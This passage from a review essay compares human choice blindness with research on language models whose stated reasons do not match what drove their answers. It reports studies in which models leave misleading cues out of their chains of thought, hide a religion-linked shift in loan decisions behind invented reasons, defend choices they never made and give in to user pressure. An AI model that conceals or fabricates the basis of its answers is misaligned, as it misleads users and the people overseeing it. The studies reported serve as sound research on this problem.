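It is less certain how far this explains the older results. In their second experiment, Grassi and colleagues showed 23 people black-and-white faces, much like the Lund photographs. Participants reported 60% of the switches at the time but later identified only 20 of the 68 they had not reported, or 29%, so many of those 68 may have gone unnoticed. Participants' pupils also widened on these trials, but another team that found the same effect in 2023 attributed it to mental effort rather than awareness.

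The design also gave participants more reasons to stay silent about a switch they had noticed. Each saw eight wrong pictures, compared with three in the Lund experiment, and so had more reason to suppose that they were part of the task. Because participants chose on a computer, they could also suppose that they had pressed the wrong key, an explanation unavailable to someone who had pointed at a photograph. Grassi and colleagues acknowledge that people may keep quiet for different reasons when the switch is done by sleight of hand. They also accept that the memory test is indirect, since a person who learns about the switches afterwards can partly work out which pictures she would never have chosen. Their results are strong evidence that silence is a poor measure of whether people missed a switch, at least on a screen, but they don't show that the people holding the wrong photographs in 2005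 had noticed.

### A mistaken choice or a changed one?

Psychologists and philosophers disagree about what a participant's reasons describe when she really hasn't noticed the switch. On the choice error account, she still prefers the first face and is wrong about which one she chose. On the choice change account, believing that she chose the second face has made her prefer it. Her reasons then describe a real preference, but it formed only a few seconds earlier, and she hasn't noticed that her preference changed.

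People's later behaviour suggests that accepting a switch sometimes changes their preferences. When the Lund team showed people the same faces again, those who had accepted a switch tended to choose the face they had first rejected and then defended. If they had only misremembered one choice, their old preference should have returned when they saw both options again. People's views on political policies can also remain changed for at least a week after a switch.

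However, a new preference doesn't make the explanation true. "I like her smile" may accurately describe how the participant feels now, but "I chose her because she smiled" is a claim about what caused an earlier choice, and the participant never made that choice. Participants often used the past tense. Both accounts can therefore be right about the same person if she first makes a mistake about what she chose and the mistake then changes what she likes. Asking her to choose again before she gives any reasons would help separate the effect of the mistaken belief from the effect of giving reasons.

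Grassi and colleagues suggest that people may also knowingly change their minds because they hardly cared which picture they chose. One participant called a choice "a 50:50 decision" while giving reasons for the picture they had not chosen, and later correctly identified that switch. In both experiments, people were more likely to report a switch when they had been confident in their choice.

### Can guided recall help?

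Nisbett and Wilson did not claim that it is impossible for people to know why they made a choice. They wrote that testing this would require measures such as interrupting people mid-thought or coaching them in introspection, and they did neither.

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) took up the second idea in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings*. They repeated the experiment with switched photographs, but for some of the choices an expert interviewer helped participants recall and describe how they had made the choice before they had to justify it. With this help, participants detected the switch in 80% of cases, compared with 20.4% in the Lund experiment, by the figures that Petitmengin and colleagues use. The researchers agree with Nisbett and Wilson that people are usually unaware of how they decide, but conclude that specific mental acts can give people access to the process.

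The increase is impressive, but the guidance changed several things at once. A long conversation about a choice draws attention to it and lets the participant rehearse what the chosen face looked like. It may also make her more willing to contradict the experimenter, by showing that he takes her experience seriously. Any of these changes could raise detection without giving her better access to her reasons. Grassi and colleagues, for instance, cite the study as evidence that people miss switches when they aren't paying attention.

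A comparison group could help separate these effects. Its members would spend the same amount of time with an interviewer but describe only the faces, not how they had decided. If they caught as many switches, better memory for the faces would be enough to explain the result.

Even if guided recall clearly helped people notice switches, that would not show that it made their reasons more accurate, because people can notice a switch without knowing why they chose the original face. A participant could vividly remember pointing to the dark-haired woman and still not know what attracted her to that face. To find out whether guidance improves the reasons, researchers would need to use it on choices whose causes they already know. For example, they could guide shoppers through their memory of choosing between identical stockings and see whether any mentioned the stockings' position on the table.

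## Do language models invent reasons for their own answers?

Researchers can find out what influenced a language model's answer more easily than what influenced a shopper's choice. They can ask the model a question twice, changing one detail, and see whether the answer changes. If it does, they can check whether the model's explanation mentions that detail. Nisbett and Wilson could not do this with an individual shopper, who would remember the first judgment when judging the same stockings again.

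Tests of this kind show that models often leave out what caused their answers. There is less evidence that they make up a reason instead, but some of it is strong.

### Hidden cues

Miles Turpin and colleagues published an early version of the test in 2023. As Young (2026) describes in *Lie to Me*, they put misleading cues into prompts, for instance by attributing one answer to an authority. The cues systematically changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them.

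In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested six kinds of cue on two reasoning models. When a cue changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Chains of thought that omitted the cue tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it.

Young extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a cue and then with each of six cues that pointed to a wrong answer. Young counted a cue as influential only if the model changed its answer to the one the cue suggested, which happened 10,276 times. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that 69.7% of the chains of thought in these cases had relied on the cue. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.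 The rate varied widely with the type of cue but little with the size of the model.

| What the cue told the model | Influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's data tags list this answer as correct | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
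| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The table omits the sixth cue, which always listed the suggested answer first, because it rarely changed an answer. Models most often acknowledged cues that involved breaking a rule, and least often acknowledged an appeal to their own consistency.

These percentages depend heavily on how they are measured. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly double its 2025 figure. Young suggests that the newer cues were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the judge accepted more kinds of statement as an acknowledgement. A second automatic method gave an average of 82.6% for the same 10,276 answers, instead of 69.7%.

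The test also counts every change of answer as an effect of the cue. A model undecided between two options might have switched after any extra sentence. Young did not add an irrelevant sentence for comparison, so in an unknown share of the cases where the model didn't acknowledge the cue, the cue may have had no effect.

In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched the chain of thought and the final answer separately for words connected with the cue. In 55.4% of the 10,506 cases where a model's answer followed a cue, such words appeared only in the chain of thought. They appeared in both texts in 32.4% of cases and in neither in 11.8%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used them in 93% of its chains of thought but in none of its 819 answers, so someone who read only the answers would have seen reasons with no sign of the cue.

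A keyword search is a crude measure, however, because it counts a model that mentions the professor only to dismiss his opinion. The search found some mention of the professor in 97.6% of the cases where models had followed him. Claude Sonnet 4, asked whether the reasoning relied on him, counted only 53.9% as acknowledgements.

### Leaving out a reason and inventing one

An explanation that omits a cause may still be accurate in what it does say. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that many explanations that fail hidden-cue tests are incomplete rather than unfaithful. The researchers had three small models answer each question many times, then measured how often at least one explanation in a set of a given size mentioned the cue. With 16 explanations and the professor cue, the rate for Google's Gemma 3 4B was close to 90%, far above its rate for a single explanation.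 The other two models stayed below 50%.

This shows that a model that leaves the cue out of one explanation may still mention it in another. But users usually see one explanation, not 16, and the reasons it does give may have had no influence on the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes faithful reasoning, in which the prompt influences the answer through the chain of thought, from unfaithful reasoning, in which the prompt can also influence the answer directly. The paper describes a typical failure in which a misleading hint changes the answer while the chain of thought stays almost the same. The chain of thought then can't explain why the answer changed.

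*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of invented reasons in loan decisions. Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion, and it rejected one and approved the other. It treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in the rejection, but said in the approval that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. It did not cite religion in either decision.

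The researchers looked for such influences on how seven models screened job candidates, loan applicants and prospective students. A language model read a few applications and suggested details that might matter. The researchers then created pairs of applications that differed in one of these details and looked for a consistent shift in decisions. They counted a detail as mentioned if the model brought it up in connection with the decision, even to say that it was not a factor. Across 2,500 loan applications, belonging to a minority religion raised Claude's approval rate by 3.7 percentage points. When the decision changed within a pair, Claude mentioned religion only 12.4% of the time.

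The 3.7 points are a net average, so they don't prove that religion decided any particular case. Other differences in wording may have changed some decisions. The researchers can be sure that religion mattered overall, as Nisbett and Wilson could be about the position of the stockings, but less sure that it mattered for the applicant in the example. Even so, the debt ratio can't explain why Claude treated the two applications differently, because it was the same in both.

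### Swapped preferences

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted the Lund team's switched-photograph experiment to text and ran it on both people and models. Companies train language models partly on the choices of paid raters, who read two answers from an AI system and pick the better one. Wu recruited 50 people online to judge 20 pairs each in this way. After some choices, Wu showed participants their chosen answer by itself on a new page and asked for their reasons. On four trials per person, the page showed the rejected answer instead, under a heading that labeled it as the participant's choice.

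Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected, and 39 of the 50 people objected to none. One participant compared two answers to a question about why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose the one that discussed the planet Venus. The page then displayed the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet and as the brightest object in the sky after the moon and the sun. The participant praised that answer's "specific and accurate information" and cited the claim about brightness.

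But most undetected swaps did not produce an explanation like this. Wu had several language models compare each explanation with the two answers, then checked their classifications by hand.

| What the participant wrote | Swapped trials (of 200) |
|---|---|
| An objection that this was the wrong answer | 18 (9%) |
| Reasons that fitted the answer originally chosen | 69 (34.5%) |
| Reasons that fitted the answer on the page | 42 (21%) |
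| Praise too vague to fit either one | 71 (35.5%) |

Only the 42 explanations in the third row are clearly confabulated. The 69 in the second row may be faithful. Someone who remembered the chosen answer and barely looked at the page could have given their real reasons for it. So the 91% measures how rarely people objected, and the rate of clear invention was less than a quarter of that.

Nine people who had not objected during the task described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards, which fits Grassi and colleagues' finding that silence is a poor measure of whether people noticed a swap. Participants may also have had only weak preferences. Their choices agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

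Wu then tested fifteen language models, all from 2024 or 2025, on 200 pairs of answers. For each pair, the model chose an answer and explained why. In the next message, the user calmly said the model had chosen the other answer and asked what made that one stronger. Nine models accepted this in no more than 1.5% of trials, while the other six did so in 4.1% to 33%. In a pilot, the model DeepSeek-V3 had called Response A "unhelpful and repetitive". When the user said the model had preferred Response A, it praised the same response as focused, clear and relevant.

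In these trials, the model could reread its choice and reasons. Wu therefore repeated the test with the reasons removed, leaving only the letter of the model's answer. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false attribution in 51.7% of trials, up from 1.5%. Three other models also accepted it significantly more often, one accepted it less often, and six still detected it almost every time.

Wu concludes that some models detect the swap by shallow text matching rather than by monitoring themselves. That is a reasonable reading of R1's result, but unlike a split-brain patient explaining a shovel, R1 still had access to the letter it had chosen. It may have relied on the user's message over its own record, or treated the message as a request to argue for the other answer. The 51.7% is therefore an uncertain measure of confabulation. R1's large increase was also not typical of the fifteen models.

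Wu also tested whether models would give in to pressure. The user correctly stated which answer the model had chosen, said the other answer was much better, and asked the model to reconsider. A coding error spoiled this condition for two models. Among the other thirteen, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%.

A model that gives in to the user, a tendency researchers call sycophancy, has changed its verdict but has not necessarily said anything false about its earlier choice. Several models that almost always corrected the false attribution still gave in to pressure, so they abandoned a choice they could identify as their own. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) reports that models not under pressure can resist changing an answer that is visible to them and identifiable as their own. The 91.4% measures how easily a user can get a model to change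 its answer, so it should not be counted as evidence that models invent reasons.

### A choice that never happened

Wu's models had made the choice they were later asked about. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, asked two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, about a choice they had not made. The prompt listed ten numbered options and told the model to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". The experimenter's program inserted that reply instead of letting the model generate it, and later asked the model which option it had chosen.

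In this game, the text up to "DONE" was the same every time, so the model was in the same state every time and could not have already settled on option 3 in one run and option 8 in another. It could have favoured one number in every run, but its later answers were spread across the ten options. The program determined the number only when it selected a token for the answer.

Shkolnikov checked that the models could retrieve a secret choice if there was one. When the prompt stated that the secret choice was option 8, they gave that answer a probability of about 99.9%. In a separate test that asked for the value listed beside the option, both models answered correctly in all 160 cases.

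The program then picked a number at random from the model's probabilities and added it to the conversation. After that, the models stuck to that number about 99% of the time. When the experimenter asked why they had chosen it, they gave reasons for that number, although the text contained none. In a control, the prompt gave both a choice and a reason for it (the option was even-numbered), and the models repeated that reason.

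This is strong evidence of post-hoc rationalisation, because the random draw came before the reason and did not depend on it. It applies to choices that are not recorded in the text. If a reasoning model wrote down a number in a private chain of thought before replying, it would have made a real choice and could report it later by reading it back.

### Does the stated reason do any work?

Some reasons contain a testable claim. If a model says it rejected an option because the description lacked a certain fact, an experimenter can add the fact and ask again. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, did this with six small open-weight models, asking them to compare short profiles of people or films.

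Rastogi asked Meta's Llama 3.1 8B which of two films had the director who died later. Llama chose *Nootrukku Nooru*, and its explanation was that it had ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because that film's profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi then added a sentence from another film's profile, which stated that the director had died in 2010. The sentence was not true of *The Hole in the Wall*, but it supplied the detail that Llama's explanation had described as missing. Llama switched its answer to *The Hole in the Wall* and cited the new sentence.

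To test whether any change to the profile could cause a switch like this, Rastogi also tried an irrelevant sentence of about the same length, about a season of Chilean football. He then added each of the two sentences to a film that Llama had not mentioned. None of these three changes affected Llama's choice, so the stated reason seems to have mattered in this case.

The overall results are less clear. The table shows how often the model chose the edited option after one sentence but not after the other. The first and third rows come from the same three models, and the second from three others.

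| Test | Switched only for the named fact | Switched only for the irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected option, four options | 25 | 7 |
| Rejected option, four options, other models | 10 | 6 |
| Rejected option, six options | 32 | 15 |
| Unmentioned option, four options | 17 | 6 |
| Unmentioned option, six options | 22 | 5 |

Rastogi made twelve comparisons and corrected for the chance that some would look significant by luck. Of the five in the table, only the first and last remained significant, and the last depended on a single model. Rastogi had designed the experiment to detect the fourth, which was not significant after the correction. The strongest of the twelve results was unrelated to the stated reason. With six options, the same irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when added to the rejected option (36 cases) than to the unmentioned one (9 cases). The model's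 choice may simply be most sensitive to any change in its runner-up.

The first row comes from about 380 questions, so the named fact made a difference in only a small minority of them. The other reasons weren't necessarily invented, because an option can have several faults, and correcting one may not make it the best choice. Rastogi concludes that nobody yet knows whether a stated reason caused the original rejection.

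He also found, without relying on a causal argument, that about 32% of the specific complaints were false, because the profile contained the fact that the model said was missing. Some of these complaints may still have been faithful, since a model that overlooked the fact could have correctly reported the mistaken belief that led to its choice, as Sylvia did with her stockings.

Rastogi also found that models explained what a rejected option lacked in 20.8% of cases without being asked to, and in 72.5% when asked. About the same share of these explanations was false in both conditions, so asking increased the number of false explanations without making each explanation less reliable.

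### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can sometimes compare a model's explanation with the computation that produced the answer. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), by Anthropic, describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part estimates roughly how large the sum is, while another works out its last digit. Together they give 95. But when asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the 1.

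That method gives the right answer, but Claude had not used it, so its explanation was unfaithful. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from text written by people, but had to develop its own way of calculating. This suggestion resembles Nisbett and Wilson's theory that people explain themselves by drawing on common knowledge. Anyone who had been to school could have given Claude's explanation after seeing only the problem.

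Claude's written reasoning sometimes matched how it computed the answer. To find the square root of 0.64, it wrote that it had used the square root of 64, and the researchers found this step in its internal activity. When they asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but they could find no trace of it. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint to find steps that would lead to that answer.

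*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes the limits of the method behind these findings. The researchers build an approximate copy of the model from parts that are easier to interpret and trace how those parts affect one another. They then alter the corresponding activity in the real model to see whether its output changes as expected. The tracing gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from the successes.

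Even in those cases, the researchers saw only a small part of the computation. The addition result is therefore more convincing than the cosine result, because they found Claude using a different method from the one it described. For the cosine, they only failed to find the described method. Neither result shows how often models misdescribe their own methods. Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from October 2024, and current models may add numbers differently.

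Other experiments suggest that a model's account of itself is not always an outsider's guess. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets out four conditions for calling a self-report introspective:

- It is accurate.
- It depends on the internal state that it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report.
- The model did not work it out by reading its own earlier output.
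- The model registered the state internally before or while reporting it, instead of just blurting out whatever word the state made likely.

Lindsey does not demonstrate the fourth condition directly, but designed some of the tests to give indirect evidence of it.

In one experiment, Lindsey inserted "bread" as Claude Opus 4.1's reply at a point where it made no sense. When asked about it, Claude said the word was an accident. Lindsey then repeated the test, but first added the pattern of internal activity that represents bread to Claude's activity from before the reply. This time Claude accepted the word as intentional.

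Both versions of the conversation were identical up to that point, so the text alone cannot explain the difference. Claude's answer must have depended partly on its earlier internal activity, which someone reading the transcript could not have used. Yet its claim of intention was false, because Lindsey had inserted the word. This false self-explanation is unusual because Claude had some access to the relevant evidence, but Lindsey had tampered with it.

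Claude's initial refusal doesn't show that it was better at noticing a switch than the people shown switched photographs, most of whom accepted a face that they had rejected. "Bread" was an absurd reply, while the other face was a plausible choice.

Planted beliefs can lead to more elaborate inventions. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (Ou, 2026), models made up stories about the user to defend false beliefs about what the user had asked for.

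Lindsey stresses that introspection usually fails. In another experiment, he told models that he might plant a thought and asked whether they noticed one. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the planted thought about 20% of the time. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that they almost never claimed to notice a planted thought when there was none. Even in successful trials, the models added details that nobody could verify. Claude once described a planted thought as "overly intense", for example. Lindsey thinks the prompt may have encouraged such embellishments.

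A model may be able to name a planted concept without introspection, because planting the concept makes the model more likely to talk about it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested this by removing the planted concept before the model began its reply. The models then named the concept correctly far less often, and their wrong guesses were unrelated to it in meaning. A model can apparently detect that something has interfered with its activity and then make up what it was.

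## How close is the parallel between people and models?

Split-brain patients, people who accept a switched photograph, and language models can all fluently explain their behaviour with reasons that did not produce it. But their explanations miss the real cause in different ways.

| | Split-brain patient | Person who accepts a switched photograph | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What caused the behaviour** | A picture or command that only the right hemisphere received | Unknown, but the person chose the other face | A cue in the prompt, a random draw, or something unknown |
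| **What the explaining process could see** | The action, but not the picture or command | The wrong face, and any remaining memory of the choice | The text so far, and intermediate results from computing it |
| **Can the original choice be recovered?** | Yes, if the right hemisphere can point or spell | Sometimes, from memory | Yes, if the text records it, but there may have been no choice |
| **Possible motive** | Relieving stress, or obliging the experimenter | Seeming consistent, or obliging the experimenter | None known, though training may reward plausible reasons |
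| **Is the account believed?** | Unclear | Sometimes, since later choices can shift | Disputed |
| **Does it last?** | Unknown | At least a week for some political views | While it stays in the model's input |

The split-brain patient is the clearest case of missing access. P.S.'s left hemisphere had not received the snow scene, so he could not have mentioned it in speech, however carefully he thought. But someone who accepts a switched photograph saw both faces and chose one, and may still remember the face they chose.

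A language model has the best access of the three to what produced its answer, at least in principle. Nearly all current models are transformers, which compute intermediate values at every token and can draw on them at every later step. When a model explains an answer from earlier in the same conversation, the values behind that answer are normally still available, and so is any cue in the prompt. If the explanation omits the cue, it is not because the model lacked the information. But the model may not use those values to explain itself.

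### Do philosophers' definitions fit models?

The philosopher William Hirstein, in *Brain Fiction* (2005), sets six conditions for confabulation. A person must make a claim, believe it and be confident in it. The thought behind the claim must be ill-grounded, and the person must not know this but should. Whether models meet the conditions about belief depends on whether they have beliefs. The "should know" condition is also hard to apply to models. Hirstein blames a failure in the brain processes that normally check a thought, and nobody has described a healthy model whose checks work. Healthy people who defend the wrong photograph don't clearly meet this condition either.

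Bortolotti's account is easier to apply because it concerns how an explanation relates to the evidence. She argues that confabulators may be right about what they prefer and wrong only about why. One ill-grounded explanation often leads to other ill-grounded beliefs. But confabulators usually lack the information for a better explanation, and giving a poor one helps them see themselves as competent and coherent.

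A model's invented reason can be ill-grounded in the same way. It is harder to claim that models benefit from confabulating as people do, since nothing shows that a model gains from seeing itself as coherent. A model with the decisive cue in its prompt is also not ignorant in the way that Bortolotti's shoppers are.

### The case for the parallel

The best argument for the parallel is that both people and models may explain their behavior using general knowledge of what would be a good reason, when they lack the actual cause or do not consult it. This would explain why Nisbett and Wilson's readers agreed with outside observers, and why Claude 3.5 Haiku described the school method of addition. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) cites the philosopher Peter Carruthers for the view that people learn about their own minds by the same inferences they apply to others.

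Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, found models making such inferences about their own temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. They asked four models to write a sentence and then judge whether their temperature was high or low. Models nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the real setting. They were no more accurate than other models that judged the same sentences, and neither group did better than chance. However, the test is hard because the program applies the temperature after the model has computed its probabilities, so the model may contain no trace of it.

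Something like a disconnection can also arise inside a model. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters to make choices for 100 invented characters, such as Gregor Samsa buying a washing machine. The researchers randomly set how much each character cared about five attributes, such as noise and price, and never stated these amounts in the training data. They then asked the model to report them.

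Early in training, the model's choices followed the intended preferences closely (a correlation of 0.82), but its reports were only weakly correlated with its choices (0.25). With more training on choices alone, the correlation between reports and choices rose to 0.83. The researchers then trained smaller add-ons to both versions and compared which of the model's 64 layers, or successive stages of computation, mattered most. Reporting relied most on layer 38 in all versions. Choosing also relied most on layer 38 in the versions with accurate reports, but on layer 49 in the others. Perhaps the versions with inaccurate reports stored the preferences too late in the sequence for the reporting process to use them.

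### The case against the parallel

Language models have no known counterpart to Gazzaniga's interpreter. The same network produces both the answer and the explanation. The result from Atkinson and colleagues shows only that two tasks can depend on different stages of a network.

People and models also differ in how long an invented reason can affect them. Someone who explains why they chose a face they had actually rejected may later come to prefer that face. A model's parameters normally stay fixed during a conversation, so an invented reason affects later answers only while it remains in the text. A new conversation starts without it, unless software has saved it or a company later trains the model on it.

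The most serious objection to the parallel is that models learn from vast amounts of text in which people justify themselves, and some of those people were confabulating. A model could reproduce such passages without inferring anything about its own behaviour. Its resemblance to a confabulating person would then not be evidence of a shared process.

This objection is hard to test, because people also learn from one another what counts as a good reason. One approach is to choose behaviour that has no ready-made explanation in human writing, such as Gregor Samsa's random preferences. The model eventually reported these fairly accurately, which imitation alone can't explain. But this result also counts against reading every self-report as a confabulation.

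### Are they explanations at all?

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a model's accounts of its own outputs are not real explanations, because a real explanation would refer to the training data, parameters or internal activity that produced the output. When a user asks a model to explain itself, the program runs the model again to produce text that satisfies the request. If the second run has no access to information about the first, its output cannot reflect that information.

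Sarkar calls chatbots' accounts of their own output "exoplanations", because they stand outside the output they are supposed to explain. He thinks even "post-hoc rationalisation" implies too much reflection. He wants chatbots to warn users that they cannot explain their own behaviour, and then offer arguments for and against the answer, which he thinks can help people think critically.

The argument's "if" condition may not hold. Intermediate values from the first run are usually available to the second, and Lindsey's experiment with the word "bread" suggests that models sometimes use them. Sarkar also holds models to a higher standard than people meet. He grants that people's explanations of themselves rarely mention psychological or neurological mechanisms but still serve everyday purposes. A model's explanation, such as "I chose B because the professor did", could likewise be faithful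 without mentioning any parameters.

His main example also doesn't show that models cannot explain themselves. Two New York lawyers asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had given them were real, and it replied that they were. This reply is a good reason to distrust a model's assurances, but it was a false claim about the world, not an account of why the model had produced the citations.

### Does a model know itself better than an outsider does?

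People usually know they are hungry without looking in a mirror, while everyone else has to infer it from outward signs. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses this example to illustrate people's privileged access to their own mental states. To test for such access in models, researchers train two models on the same examples of the first one's behaviour, then ask both to predict what the first will do in new cases. If the first model predicts better, it probably has information that the examples did not contain.

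Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran this test in *Looking Inward*, with questions such as what the second character of a model's answer would be. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour better than the stronger GPT-4o predicted it, and GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour better than Llama did. More training data didn't close the gap. When the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour with further training, its predictions fitted the new behaviour better (35.4%) than the old (21.7%).

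Predicting an answer is different from knowing the reason for it. Binder and colleagues suspect that the models internally compute the answer they would give and then read off its second character. This would explain why the models failed to predict features of long answers, such as the name of the main character in a story. Singh and colleagues accept that such a model has privileged access, but argue that introspection in the strong sense also requires the model to represent its own internal states as internal states.

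Predicting whether a hint will change an answer is closer to explaining the answer. Binder and colleagues found no advantage for self-prediction on this task. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports a large advantage in predicting how a model's answer would change without the hint.

| What the models predicted | Target model | Its own accuracy | The other model's accuracy |
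|---|---|---|---|
| Features of short answers (Binder and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| Features of short answers (Binder and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| Being swayed by hints or follow-up questions (Binder and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 70B | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |
| The answer without a hint (Li and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% (Llama 3.1 8B) |

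In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied more natural behaviour. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 replies. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", only one reply in 30 contained the error. They then trained models to predict whether edits like this would change a reply. A model trained on another model's behaviour predicted that behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own.

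Karvonen and colleagues used almost the same pair of small models as Li and colleagues, so the difference probably comes from the task. A model may be able to work out internally how it would answer a multiple-choice question without a hint, but doing the same for a long reply is much harder.

In another experiment by Li and colleagues, models described what patterns in Llama 3.1 8B's internal activity represented. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 out of 100, but its predecessor scored 77.0 and a version trained to follow instructions scored 77.1. Being similar to the model whose activity is described may therefore matter more than being that model. Song and Mahowald (2025) accounted for this in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, which tested 21 models. They checked whether a model's statements about grammar and word prediction matched its own probabilities better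 than they matched the probabilities of a model with nearly identical knowledge, and they found no sign of introspection.

Ordinary explanations can be tested in a similar way. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to make judgments such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain them. Five other models then predicted the first model's judgment of a similar patient, with and without its explanation. If *A* is their accuracy with the explanation and *B* their accuracy without it, the score is

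(*A* − *B*) / (1 − *B*),

which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered. Scores ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, so all 18 models' explanations helped on average.

The researchers then replaced each explanation with one from another company's model that had given the same answer. Scores fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, for example from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family. The other models' explanations therefore provided about nine-tenths of the benefit, much as the observers' guesses did in 1977. The remaining tenth is evidence of privileged access, although some of it may come from the models' private chains of thought. The Gemma 3 models, which had no private chains of thought, showed the smallest advantage for their own explanations.

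Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that faithfulness tests often ignore chance, since a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Mayne and colleagues estimated the effect of chance for Qwen3 32B. Someone who always knew the model's most likely answer would have scored 77.8%, while the model's explanations scored 35.6%, so chance accounts for only about a third of the shortfall from 100%.

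Singh and colleagues raise a different problem with experiments in which models report planted thoughts. They used only the prompt to push four open-weight models towards a concept, without altering the models' internal activity. The models still often reported that someone had planted a thought. The models may have detected something unusual without being able to identify its source.

### Can training make self-explanations more faithful?

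Qwen3-8B correctly described the effect of a hint 8.9% of the time before training and 83.4% afterwards. But the question specified which hint to consider, and a faithful explanation has to identify the influence without that help.

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues trained two small models to explain their decisions faithfully (*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, July 2026). They inserted a word or a hint into a question and checked whether the model's decision changed. They rewarded explanations for mentioning the insertion if it had changed the decision, and for leaving it out if it had not. The researchers measured faithfulness as the correlation between an insertion's influence on the decision and its mention in the explanation.

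With inserted words, the score rose from near zero to 0.536 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.404 for Qwen3-8B. With hints, it rose to 0.664 and 0.607. It was less useful to train models only to answer yes or no about whether an insertion had mattered. They learned to detect the influence but still didn't mention it in their explanations.

The gains carried over to new sets of questions, with scores as high as 0.691, but hardly at all to new kinds of influence. Llama scored 0.178 on hints after training only on inserted words. Training on hints did not help Llama with inserted words, and for Qwen, neither kind of training helped with the other.

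The scores warrant caution for two reasons. The paper prints identical hint scores for both training methods, which may be a mistake. The researchers also labelled insertions as influential or not by testing the models before training. If a model's decisions then shifted to match those labels, its score could rise without its explanations becoming more honest about the original behaviour.

An experiment from June 2026 suggests that a model's explanations can track changes in its behaviour. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to explain its original behaviour, with a penalty for changing its answers. Some answers changed anyway. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanations fitted the new behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgments and 63% for refusals. Without the penalty, they fitted the old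 behaviour better. Each model was trained and tested on only one kind of cue, so it is unclear whether a general skill emerged.

The form of the explanation also affects how far training carries over. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports fairly consistent gains on new tasks when models named the words that mattered, but models struggled when they had to say which words to remove or had to rewrite the text to change the answer.

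Karvonen and colleagues got further by training on thousands of varied behaviours. Their models became better at predicting the effects of editing prompts from a new source, and the effects of hints, which the training had not targeted. But these were yes-or-no predictions about edits someone else had proposed. When the researchers trained models to explain their behaviour in their own words, a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters became better at recognising a hint's influence (from 59% to 68%), but one with 8 billion did not. For other behaviour, the trained models' explanations helped weaker models predict what the trained model would do, but misled stronger ones with specific, confident claims that were often wrong.

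## What do models do when asked to explain something false?

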